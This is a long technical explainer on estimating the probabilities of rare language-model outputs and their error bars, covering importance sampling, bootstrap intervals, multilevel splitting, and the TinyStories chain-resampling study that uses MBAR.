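To bootstrap a weighted estimate, the analyst records w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) for every sample, which is the weight for a hit and zero for a miss, and resamples these values. The misses must be included so that the number of hits varies between resamples, as it would between fresh samples. Some methods compute P only up to a constant factor, so they divide the total weight of the hits by the total weight of all the samples instead of by n. The analyst must then recompute both totals in every resample.

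The standard deviation of the resampled averages is p̂√(1/ESS − 1/n), the same as the formula gives, but the percentiles also reflect any skewness. The interval is reliable when many hits contribute substantially to the estimate and the sample isn't missing any important kind of hit. If all hits have equal weights, the number of hits is binomial, as in direct sampling, so the same results apply and about 30 hits is a reasonable minimum.

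### When a few weights dominate

The weight of a completion is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models compound. Suppose P and Q typically differ by about 20% on each token, so that the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Over 200 independent tokens, the log weight has a standard deviation of about 3. If the log weights are normally distributed and every draw is a hit, half of p comes from completions with weights in the top 0.13%. A sample of 1,000 contains 1.35 of these completions on average, and 26% of samples contain none.

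The variance depends on even larger weights. Half of E[w²f] comes from weights so large that they appear about once in a billion draws. A sample of 1,000 almost never includes one, so the estimated standard error is almost always too low. The true relative standard error is about 285%, which corresponds to an ESS of 0.12, but the ESS computed from a sample with any hits is always at least 1.

If the weights have no upper limit, the variance can be infinite. K. B. Athreya proved in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (1987) that the bootstrap of a mean is then inconsistent. No matter how large the sample is, its largest value remains comparable in size to the total random error. A resample may include that value once, several times or not at all, so the bootstrap distribution depends heavily on one observation and varies between experiments. Bootstrapping a maximum causes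 much the same problem, and using resamples smaller than the dataset can help in both cases.

A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible completions, so the variance is finite whenever Q gives every hit a positive probability. This helps little in practice. The variance in the 200-token example is finite, but even a million samples would probably miss the weights that account for half of it.

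Experimenters can cap the weights at 1/α by drawing a fraction α of the samples from the original model and weighting every sample as a draw from the resulting mixture.

### When the sampler misses one kind of hit

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, split equally between two kinds of completion. For example, a model might reveal a dangerous recipe either in plain prose or inside computer code. The experimenter's modified model gives the prose version in half of its completions and the code version in one per million. Each prose hit then has a weight of 10⁻⁶, and each code hit has a weight of 0.5.

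A sample of 10,000 completions contains about 5,000 prose hits and, 99% of the time, no code hits. When there are no code hits, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with an apparent relative standard error of 1%.

| Code hits in the sample | Share of experiments | Estimate of p | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One | 1% | 5.05 × 10⁻⁵ | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

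The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare estimates that are 50 times too high balance the common ones that are half the true value. Its true standard error is 5 × 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the usual bootstrap estimate. The 95% interval contains p in about 1% of experiments. A hundred times as many samples would make the interval ten times narrower, but 37% of experiments would still contain no code hits.

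Limiting the weights would not solve this problem. If a tenth of the 10,000 samples came from the original model, no weight could exceed 10, but those 1,000 completions would include a code hit only once in 2,000 experiments. A Bayesian analyst could put a prior on the probability of hits that the sampler misses, but without any such hits in the sample, the posterior would be almost the same as the prior.

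Samplers can miss hits in this way when the definition of the event changes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tuned two samplers to TinyStories completions that a toxicity classifier scored at 5 or more. One sampler used a modified model. The other, introduced by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learns to predict which partial texts will lead to the desired result. Both estimates were within 8% of a direct-sampling reference. When Liu and colleagues reused the samples to estimate the probability of scores of 3 or more, the estimates were 58% and 61% too low, because the samplers had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

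### A benchmark with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2025) ran the first controlled test of importance sampling for rare language model outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the paper behind ARC's findings. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random prompts. To find the true probability of each target token, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution.

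Even 4.3 billion runs give imprecise estimates for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times on average, and the exact 95% interval after four hits is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The expected count for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ is about 43,000, so the error is negligible.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

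The loss depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate, so it treats common and rare tokens alike. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The heavier penalty on underestimates suits safety work, where they are usually worse. ARC used this loss to rank the methods, with importance sampling first and direct sampling last.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ap̂ᶜ + b. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero, because the search had found no prompt that triggered the token. Bootstrapping those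 samples would give the interval [0, 0], as it does when direct sampling produces no hits.

Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with one that remains finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method had a lower loss than QLD, an extrapolation method, for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. But QLD did better under a heavy penalty for underestimates, because its estimates tend to be too high.

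### Harmful responses from a modified model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full responses. They estimated the probability, for each prompt separately, that a model would give a harmful response at temperature 1. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and two of the models on 20 prompts each for flattery and made-up facts. In every case, another language model graded the responses.

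They drew the samples from an altered version of each model that misbehaves more often. Stronger alterations produce more hits but also more uneven weights, so they compared several versions and chose one using the weighted hits already sampled. A kind of hit that no version had produced could not affect this choice. They also kept the altered model close to the original, partly by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. Mixing guarantees a finite variance but only weakly limits the weights. If the original model's share at each token is one half, a weight can still reach 10³⁰ after 100 tokens.

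The weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 direct completions with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues give no intervals or effective sample sizes for the weighted estimates. They report the average log ratio between the weighted and direct estimates, which measures agreement across many prompts but gives no error bar for any single prompt. They do acknowledge that the direct estimates are uncertain, and give the example of ten hits in 10,000, a rate of 10⁻³, for which the exact interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ (the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴).

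Comparing weighted estimates with direct ones is informative only where direct sampling finds several hits. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no direct hits, which distorts the comparison for rarer responses. If p is 10⁻⁵, about 10% of prompts have at least one hit in 10,000 completions, and for those prompts the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. A perfect weighted estimate would therefore look at least ten times too low.

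Some published estimates are far below this range. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². Ten thousand direct completions with no harmful response would only show that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a limit 60 million times higher than the estimate. If the altered model had missed some other kind of harmful response, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher than estimated.

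Angell and colleagues also had another model rewrite each request 25 times. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the estimate by several orders of magnitude. To check this, they drew 100 direct completions for each request's highest-estimate rewrite. With Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these rewrites produced a harmful response, compared with 11% of the original requests. This confirms that many of the high estimates were real, but 100 completions are too few to test the low ones.

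An independent rerun by Liu and colleagues was less favourable. With 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the method's ESS was between 1 and 6 in three categories of harmful request. For illegal goods, the ESS was 1 and the estimate was 5.7 × 10⁻³, more than twice the direct estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻³. However, the altered model used in the rerun may not have been well chosen. For disinformation, it produced hits in 2.3% of samples, slightly fewer than the original model's 2.6%.

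### Splitting a rare event into levels

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a series of commoner ones. Suppose a grader gives each completion a harm score, and a hit is any score above some high limit. Let F₁ be the event that the score exceeds a low threshold, F₂ the event that it exceeds a higher one, and so on up to Fₘ, the hit itself. Each event includes the next, so

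p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

The experimenter draws N completions, keeps those above the first threshold, and makes randomly varied copies of them until there are N again. The experimenter then counts how many exceed the second threshold. The software usually sets each threshold so that a fixed share of the current samples, such as 10%, exceeds it. At 10%, estimating a probability of one in a million takes six levels.

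The estimate is a product, so the relative variances of its factors approximately add up. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, give the formula

(relative standard error)² ≈ (m(1 − p₀) / (Np₀)) × (1 + γ)

where p₀ is the share that passes each level. The number γ measures the correlation between samples at the same level, and is zero if they are independent. With six levels of 1,000 independent samples and p₀ = 0.1, the relative standard error is about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million completions to match it. If γ is 3, the error doubles to 46%.

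The total number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the square of the logarithm of p. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes four times as many samples as estimating one of 10⁻³, compared with 1,000 times as many for direct sampling. Zuev and colleagues find that any p₀ between 0.1 and 0.3 works about equally well.

The formula ignores correlation between levels. All samples at later levels descend from the survivors of earlier ones, so if the survivors of level two all contain prose recipes, later levels may never reach the code version. Resampling within each level separately also ignores this shared ancestry. It is safer to run the whole algorithm several times and treat each run as one observation, although the runs may all miss the same kind of hit.

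Zuev and colleagues put a uniform prior on each level's conditional probability. If nⱼ of the N samples at level j pass its threshold, the posterior for that probability is Beta(nⱼ + 1, N − nⱼ + 1). Multiplying one draw from each level's posterior gives a simulated value of p. With about 100 successes at every level, the priors have little influence.

This posterior treats the samples as independent, and Zuev and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally too narrow. In a test problem with a true probability of 10⁻³ and 1,000 samples per level, the posterior's relative standard deviation was 16%, but estimates from 50 independent runs varied by 28%. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% credible interval from this posterior would contain the true value only about 74% of the time. The gap persisted with larger samples in a simulation of an earthquake-damaged building, where the relative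 standard deviation with 2,000 samples per level was 9.5% for the posterior and 13.1% across repeated runs. Dividing the counts by an estimate of 1 + γ before computing the posterior would correct for correlation within levels, but not between them.

**Splitting for language models.** Liu and colleagues split partial completions instead of finished ones. At regular checkpoints, their weighted ensemble method groups the unfinished texts by the model's internal activations or by toxicity score. It then copies texts in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. The error again accumulates because each checkpoint adds variance from the random choice of copies and the random text that follows.

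For one story prompt with a toxicity probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version reduced the variance as much as 2.2 times as many direct completions would have. Its average over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but this agreement was partly luck, because both values had much larger errors. Single runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the probability, so the average had a standard error of about 25%. The reference value had an error of 28% because it came from only 13 hits in about a million direct completions.

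Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations, using a fitted distribution in place of the true one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) splits a distribution over prompts into events of increasing severity, without access to the model's internals. Liu, Wu and colleagues combine splitting with the learned predictions of Zhao and colleagues in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

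### Checks on a weighted estimate

One quick check is to average the weights of all the samples, including the misses. This average has an expected value of exactly 1 if Q gives a positive probability to every completion the original model can produce. An average far from 1 suggests a programming error, a mismatch in sampling settings, or very uneven weights. The check would not reveal the missing code hits in the earlier example, because they contribute only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the average.

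A low ESS is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the two-recipe example, the ESS was about 5,000 when the estimate was half the true value. In the story test by Liu and colleagues, the modified-model sampler had an ESS of 747, which would normally imply an error of about 4%. But its estimates varied between runs by three times the true probability, slightly more than they would have with direct sampling and the same number of completions. The ESS may also include misses. A version of weighted ensemble with random groups had an ESS of 4,085 even though only 0.1% of its samples were hits, and its estimate was zero in 91% of runs.

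A more powerful check starts with hits from the original model, which may come from direct sampling or from incidents in use. The analyst computes Q(x) for each hit and compares its weight with those in the sample. In the two-recipe example, half of these hits would be code hits, with weights 500,000 times as large as those of the prose hits. Five independent hits would include at least one code hit with 97% probability, though finding five by direct sampling would take about five million completions. Zhao and colleagues use a similar idea to calculate upper and lower bounds on the quantity that a sampler estimates. A wide gap between the bounds indicates that the sampler represents the target poorly.

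Repeating the estimate with a differently modified model can also expose a problem if the two results disagree, whereas repeating it with the same method measures only the random error. Parulekar and Liu found that their estimates for a given token varied much less between runs than the error varied between tokens. They traced some severe underestimates to the fitted distribution, which would be equally wrong in every run.

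Direct sampling is the simplest check when p is large enough. If p is too small, an experimenter can test the same sampler on a more common version of the event, or on prompts with higher hit rates. The check needs enough hits to detect the error. If 10,000 direct completions contain ten hits, the exact interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, which still includes a weighted estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ that has missed half the probability. With 30 hits, the interval would exclude an estimate half the observed rate. Even then, the result applies to the more common event, and the rarer one may include kinds of completion that hardly contributed to the test.

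## Resampling whole Markov chains: the TinyStories study

Dorman and colleagues use importance sampling without the modified model that is usually needed to produce more hits. They take an ordinary completion and rewrite its ending thousands of times, mostly keeping changes that make the text more extreme. This produces very rare completions, but successive samples share much of their text, so the error bars have to account for correlation as well as unequal weights. The study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, handles both by resampling whole chains of rewrites.

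### The model and the two measurements

The study uses TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters. In the main experiment, every completion is 100 tokens long, is sampled at temperature 1, and continues the same 16-token prompt, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc".

Dorman and colleagues study extreme values of two measurements. One is the automated readability index (ARI), which estimates the reading age that a text requires:

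ARI = 4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43

"The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling" has 30 letters, seven words and one sentence, so its score is 2.26. A score of 1 corresponds to children aged five or six and a score of 14 to university students. A model trained on children's stories should seldom produce text with a high score, so a high score serves as an example of unwanted behaviour. Dorman and colleagues calculate the score over the prompt and completion together and cap it at 15. The other measurement is the completion's log-probability under the model, which is extreme when the text is unusually predictable or surprising.

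They divide the range of each measurement into narrow bins and estimate the probability of each bin. In the notation used so far, f(x) is 1 if the measurement of completion x falls in the bin, and p is the probability that it does.

### Tilted distributions

To produce more extreme completions, Dorman and colleagues sample from tilted versions of the model's distribution. If φ(x) is the measurement, the tilted distribution is

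P_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) P(x) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ e^(−λφ(x)) P(x)

The number λ is the bias. A negative λ favours high values of φ, a positive one favours low values, and λ = 0 gives the original model. With λ = −1, each extra point of readability multiplies a completion's relative probability by about 2.7, so a story that scores 12 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one that scores 2. Two stories with the same score keep their original relative probabilities. Among distributions with a given average score, the tilted one is closest to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

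The constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from P_λ without computing Z(λ).

### Rewriting the end of a story

The chains use transition path sampling, a method that chemists and physicists developed for simulating molecules. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current completion.
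2. Keep the text up to that position and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Measure φ for the new completion, x′.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))). If x′ is rejected, record the old completion x again.

In their conference talk, Dorman and colleagues gave an example with the prompt "The sky is" and a bias towards complex text. The current text scores −3.86 and the proposed one, which ends "blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26, so the chain is certain to accept it. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. Its acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to λ = −0.1. The random number drawn between 0 and 1 is 0.94, so the chain rejects the proposal, keeps the "dazzling" text and counts it a second time. With λ = −1, the acceptance probability would have been 0.26.

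The model's own probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. A likely ending has a high probability under the tilted distribution, but the model also proposes it proportionally more often. To measure readability, the experimenter therefore needs only a service that can continue a partly written completion, not the model's weights or token probabilities, but measuring log-probability does require the token probabilities.

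A step replaces half the completion on average, so it generates about 50 tokens instead of 100. But it seldom changes the opening words. Only one proposal in ten replaces the tenth token, and that proposal also discards almost everything that made the text extreme, so the chain will probably reject it. In the algorithm in the paper's appendix, the first token of the completion never changes. This hardly matters after "rhinoc", which has one obvious ending, but with an open-ended prompt each chain would keep the first token it started with.

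### Annealing, burn-in and the convergence filter

A chain takes time to move from ordinary text to the region that a strong bias favours. Dorman and colleagues shorten this time by annealing. Each chain runs for 40,000 steps at a weak bias, then continues from its last completion at a slightly stronger one, through ten biases in all. One set of chains moves towards high values of the measurement and another towards low values.

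The paper reports 400,000 samples per bias, or ten independent chains of 40,000 steps in each direction. This agrees with the total of roughly 400 million tokens that Dorman and colleagues report, since two directions, ten biases and ten chains of 40,000 steps make eight million completions of 50 tokens each.

The first 10% of each chain is burn-in, which they discard because it may still reflect the starting text. They then compare the chains at each bias using the Gelman–Rubin statistic. For long chains, it is approximately

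GR ≈ 1 + (variance of the chain averages) / (average variance within a chain)

If all the chains sample the same distribution and have run long enough, their averages agree and the statistic is close to 1. Dorman and colleagues discard every sample from any bias where the statistic is 1.1 or more.

This is a fairly lenient filter. The variance of a chain's average is the variance within the chain divided by the chain's effective number of independent samples. A value of 1.1 therefore means that 36,000 retained steps are equivalent to only about ten independent samples. In an illustration from the talk, three biases pass with values of 1.001, 1.005 and 1.009, which correspond to about 1,000, 200 and 110 independent samples per chain. One fails with a value of 1.14, which corresponds to about 7.

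### Combining the biased samples with MBAR

About seven million completions remain, including 200,000 that Dorman and colleagues drew directly from the original model. They combine these samples using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera developed for physics and chemistry in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (2008).

Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, gives a simpler account of the method as importance sampling. Suppose bias λₖ contributes Nₖ of the N samples. The pooled samples then behave like draws from a mixture in which each tilted distribution has the share Nₖ/N. As before, the weight of a completion is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture. P(x) cancels, leaving

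w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [(Nₖ/N) × e^(−λₖφ(x)) / Zₖ]

The weight depends on the completion's measurement but not on which chain produced it. The constants Zₖ are still unknown, but each is a sum that the same weighted samples can estimate:

Zᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ w(xₙ) e^(−λᵢφ(xₙ)), for every bias i

The constants appear on both sides, since w depends on all of them. The software can start with every Z equal to 1, compute the weights, use them to update the constants, and repeat until the constants stop changing. Shirts and Chodera note that this converges from any starting point. The equations determine only the ratios between the constants, but Z is exactly 1 for the original model, which sets the scale. The estimate for a bin is then the usual weighted average, (1/N) Σ w(xₙ)f(xₙ).

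For example, suppose φ is either 0 or 1, and φ = 1 has probability 0.001. An experimenter draws 1,000 completions from the original model and gets one with φ = 1. The experimenter draws another 1,000 from a tilted distribution that multiplies the relative probability of φ = 1 by 1,000, and 500 of them have φ = 1. The estimate of Z for the tilted distribution starts at 1, rises to 1.67, 1.89 and 1.96, and settles at about 2. Each of the 501 completions with φ = 1 then has a weight of 0.004, so the estimated probability of φ = 1 is 501 × 0.004 / 2,000, or 0.001.

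Dorman and colleagues print the mixture weight as 1/Nₖ, which looks like a misprint for the standard Nₖ/N. The printed weights do not add up to 1, and they would give the least influence to the distributions with the most samples. They would count the 200,000 direct samples 1.8 times as heavily as a bias with 360,000 samples, instead of 0.56 times. If the weights were rescaled to add up to 1, the estimates would still converge to the right answer, as they do for any fixed weights, but they would be less precise. The results are probably unaffected, because Dorman and colleagues used pymbar, the software package for Shirts and Chodera's method.

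MBAR can estimate the ratio of two distributions' normalizing constants only if the distributions overlap, directly or through others between them. If one group of biases produced only scores below 8 and the rest only scores above 10, we could not estimate from the samples how probable the high scores were relative to the low ones. Dorman and colleagues therefore check the overlap between every pair of distributions i and j. They take the draws from j and compute the average probability that a pooled sample with the same measurement came from i. They require at least 0.03 for neighbouring distributions, and every neighbouring pair meets this threshold.

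Chains at neighbouring biases can overlap well in readability even if they have all missed some kind of text with the same scores as the text they sampled. The check can't detect this because the ratio between two tilted probabilities depends only on φ, and so the overlap does too.

### Resampling the chains

Dorman and colleagues use a percentile bootstrap with the chain as its unit:

1. From the M chains, draw M at random with replacement.
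2. Discard the burn-in, recompute the Gelman–Rubin statistic for each bias, and drop the biases that fail.
3. Solve the MBAR equations again and compute the probability of every bin.
4. Repeat until there are 100 replicas, and take the third percentile at each end as the interval for each bin.

They call the result a 96% interval. The 3rd and 97th percentiles would ordinarily have 94% of the replicas between them, but the label fits if the ends are the third-lowest and third-highest of the 100 replicas, which span 96 replicas, counting both ends.

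Resampling individual completions would give intervals that are far too narrow. If the 36,000 retained steps of a chain carry only as much information as 100 independent samples, treating them all as independent makes the standard error about 19 times too small. Shirts and Chodera similarly warn that MBAR's built-in error formula may severely understate the uncertainty if the samples are correlated. They solve this by keeping only samples far enough apart in the chain to be nearly independent, which requires an estimate of how long the correlation lasts. Resampling whole chains doesn't require that estimate, because separate chains are independent however slowly each one moves.

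The bootstrap also has to keep each resampled chain whole across all ten biases. Annealing starts a chain at each new bias from its last completion at the previous one, so a chain that enters an unusual region may stay there as the bias grows. Drawing chains separately for each bias would ignore this dependence and could understate the error.

Repeating the filter inside each replica is another strength. A bias that barely passes with the original chains will fail in some replicas, so the interval includes some of the uncertainty about which data to keep. Many analyses would filter once and treat the surviving data as fixed.

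### Comparison with direct sampling

Dorman and colleagues compare this method with direct sampling at almost the same cost in generated tokens.

| | Direct sampling | Chains and MBAR |
|---|---|---|
| Completions per measurement | 4.2 million | 8 million from chains, 0.2 million direct |
| Generated tokens per completion | 100 | about 50 from chains, 100 direct |
| Total tokens | 420 million | about 420 million |
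| 96% interval | Wilson | Percentile bootstrap over chains |

The direct histogram has only a few completions in its tails, and many of its bins are empty. The MBAR histogram covers the whole range, including readability scores well above those in the training data. In the tails, the MBAR intervals are also much narrower relative to the estimates than the direct intervals are. Both measurements have strongly non-normal distributions, so a normal curve fitted to typical completions would give the wrong tail probabilities.

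The size of that advantage is harder to state, because an empty bin has no estimate to divide the error by. Dorman and colleagues substitute either half the height of the smallest non-empty bin or the MBAR estimate. After 4.2 million completions without a hit, the 96% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 10⁻⁶. Its half-width is about four times the first substitute if the smallest non-empty bin contains one completion. If the MBAR estimate is 10⁻¹⁴, the half-width is 50 million times the second substitute, but this larger advantage is real only if the MBAR estimate is about right.

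The lowest estimates are near 10⁻¹⁴. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues describe reaching this level with about a million samples as a 10⁸-fold improvement, but they mention eight million generations in their conference summary. Direct sampling would need 10¹⁴ completions to expect a single example, or 10¹⁶ tokens, which is about 24 million times as many as the study used for each measurement. The saving is enormous by any of these figures, but direct sampling can therefore check the MBAR estimates only in bins with probabilities above roughly 10⁻⁶, and the evidence for estimates between there and 10⁻¹⁴ comes only from the chains.

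Dorman and colleagues also tried four other prompts, with half as many steps per bias. The chains reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case, but for one prompt direct sampling found lower readability scores than the chains. Dorman and colleagues suggest that this prompt needed a different annealing schedule.

### The half-run test

Chains that have not run long enough give biased estimates, because they still depend on where they started. To check for this, Dorman and colleagues recompute each bin using only the first half of the steps at every bias setting used in sampling, and compare the result with the full run. If the estimate's bias is inversely proportional to the number of steps, doubling the run halves it, so the change between the two estimates equals the bias that remains.

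Dorman and colleagues first divide the change from the first-half estimate to the full-run estimate by the full-run estimate. The ratio is small in most bins but close to 1 in some tail bins. They conclude that the tail estimates may change substantially with longer runs but are probably of the right order of magnitude. That conclusion depends on the direction of the change. A ratio near 1 means the first-half estimate was either about twice the full-run estimate or about zero. If it was about twice, the estimate may well be converging. If it was about zero, the chains reached the bin only in the second half, and a longer run could raise the estimate many times over.

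They also divide the change by the half-width of the bootstrap interval, and the ratio ranges from slightly below one to about one. Chance alone would produce some change. If an estimate is the average of two independent halves, the difference between the first half and the whole has the same standard deviation as the full estimate. The half-width of a 96% interval is about two of these standard deviations. Changes that large are bigger than chance alone would usually produce, so either some bias remains or the intervals are too narrow.

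A bias of this size would greatly reduce the coverage. If the errors are normally distributed, a 96% interval contains the true value only 50% of the time when the bias equals the half-width, and 85% of the time when the bias is half that.

Dorman and colleagues recommend running longer chains rather than more chains, because extra steps reduce both bias and variance, while extra chains reduce only variance. But with a fixed budget, longer chains mean fewer chains, and the bootstrap already has few to resample.

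### Intervals from ten chains

Ten chains are a small sample, however many completions they contain. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives two reasons why the usual intervals are too narrow for small samples.

The 2014 guide gives two reasons that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small samples. First, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of independent units, or about 5% with ten chains. Second, a percentile interval behaves like one based on the normal distribution, but a small sample calls for the wider Student distribution. For a 96% interval from ten chains, the Student correction adds 17% to the width, and the two corrections together add 23%. If the chains' results were normally distributed, the uncorrected interval would cover the true value about 92% of the time.

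The table shows how these figures depend on the number of chains. The last column applies to a bin that only one chain reached.

| Chains | Standard error too small by | Widening needed for a 96% interval | Replicas that omit a given chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 63% | 33% |
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 35% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| 50 | 1% | 4% | 36% |

The corrections in the middle columns assume roughly normal results, which is unrealistic in the far tails. If one of the ten chains supplies every sample in a bin, that chain is missing from 35% of the bootstrap replicas. The interval then runs from zero to roughly three times the estimate, even if the bin contains thousands of completions. A single hit in direct sampling gives a similar interval.

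The limited number of replicas adds a smaller error. With only 100, the third-lowest value could easily lie anywhere from about the 0.6th to the 7th percentile of the full bootstrap distribution. Using more replicas would fix this without generating any new text, but would require solving the MBAR equations again for each one.

Dorman and colleagues found that chains strongly biased towards high readability scores often got stuck in highly repetitive completions. In one example, a character's name turns into a long string of "ru". The readability index counts characters per word, so a very long word scores very high, and the model gives further repetition a high probability once it has begun.

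A chain seldom leaves such text, because a new ending is usually ordinary and scores much lower. At λ = −1, the chain would accept a ten-point drop in score about once in 22,000 proposals, or roughly twice in the 40,000 steps at that bias. The cap of 15 on the index limits the size of the drop, and Dorman and colleagues report that the cap improved the sampling.

If only some chains get stuck, the results differ between chains and the bootstrap interval widens. But all ten may get stuck in repetitive text and miss fluent stories whose very long sentences score just as highly. The estimate would then be too low, as in the two-recipe example. The chains would give similar results, so the Gelman–Rubin statistic would be close to 1, the half-run test would show little change, and every bootstrap replica would miss the same stories.

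Parallel tempering, which Dorman and colleagues suggest for future work, might help. It runs chains at several biases at once and occasionally swaps their completions, so a stuck chain can receive ordinary text from a weakly biased one. The swaps would make the chains in a group dependent, so the bootstrap would have to resample whole groups.

Dorman and colleagues did not measure the coverage of their intervals, and they caution that care is needed when interpreting them in terms of coverage. Coverage can be tested directly for the less extreme bins. In a bin with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the 4.2 million direct completions include about 420 hits, enough to estimate the true probability to within about 5%. An experimenter could repeat the whole chain procedure 100 times and count how many intervals contain that value. This would take about 42 billion tokens, which is feasible for a model this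 small. The test would not show the coverage at 10⁻¹⁴, where chains are more likely to get stuck and there is no direct estimate for comparison.

### Why a yes-or-no property needs a graded proxy

Readability and log-probability both change gradually, so a chain can move towards extreme values in small steps. Many safety properties are instead yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a completion contains instructions for a weapon. Tilting on such a judgement multiplies the probability of every hit by the same factor, but it doesn't help a chain find the first one. All misses have the same value of φ, so the chain accepts every move from one miss to another and wanders among ordinary completions.

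If each new ending had a one in a billion chance of producing a hit, ten chains of 40,000 steps would have about a 0.04% chance of finding any. A stronger bias would not change this, because the bias affects the chain only after a hit appears. Multilevel splitting has a similar limitation. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE* that classical subset simulation needs a handcrafted score to define its intermediate events.

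Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend tilting on a graded proxy that correlates with the property, such as a reward model's score or a count of words that suggest unsafe text. The proxy does not have to match the property exactly. The chains keep or reject completions based on the proxy, and the analyst then applies the real yes-or-no test to the samples and adds up the weights of those that pass.

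The proxy determines which hits the chains are likely to find. Tilting on a word count doesn't make harmful completions easier to sample if they lack the listed words, so the estimate may leave them out. The overlap check would not reveal the omission. Dorman and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a safety measurement, and they list doing so with a larger model as future work.

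## Bayesian and asymptotic errors for combined samples

The bootstrap intervals in the TinyStories study depend on about ten independent chains, and Dorman and colleagues name Bayesian and asymptotic methods as possible improvements. Ding (2023) developed the Bayesian method, BayesMBAR, in *Bayesian Multistate Bennett Acceptance Ratio Methods*. Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022) developed the asymptotic method in *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis*. Both methods were designed for molecular simulations, where the main unknowns are the normalizing constants Z of the biased distributions.

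Chemists work with the free energy, which is −log Z in suitable units, so they report errors on a logarithmic scale. An error of 1 in log Z makes Z wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 2.3 makes it wrong by a factor of ten.

### Guessing which distribution a sample came from

Suppose an analyst pools the samples from all the biased distributions and hides their labels. If Nᵢ of the samples came from bias λᵢ, the probability that a completion x is one of them is

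P(i | x) = (Nᵢ e^(−λᵢφ(x)) / Zᵢ) / Σⱼ (Nⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(x)) / Zⱼ)

The analyst knows the labels and can judge a set of constants by the probability it gives those labels. Multiplying the probabilities of the true labels across all samples gives a likelihood for the constants. The statistician Charles Geyer proposed this approach in 1994 under the name reverse logistic regression. The constants that maximise the likelihood are exactly the MBAR estimates.

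The two-distribution example from the previous section shows why. It had 1,000 completions from the original model, one of them with φ = 1, and 1,000 from a tilted distribution, 500 of them with φ = 1. If Z is 2 for the tilted distribution, a completion with φ = 1 has a 99.8% chance of being from that distribution, and a completion with φ = 0 has a one in three chance. Over all 2,000 completions, these probabilities add up to 1,000, the number the experimenter drew from the tilted distribution. With Z = 4 they would add up to only about 800. The constants that solve the MBAR equations make the expected and actual numbers agree for every distribution.

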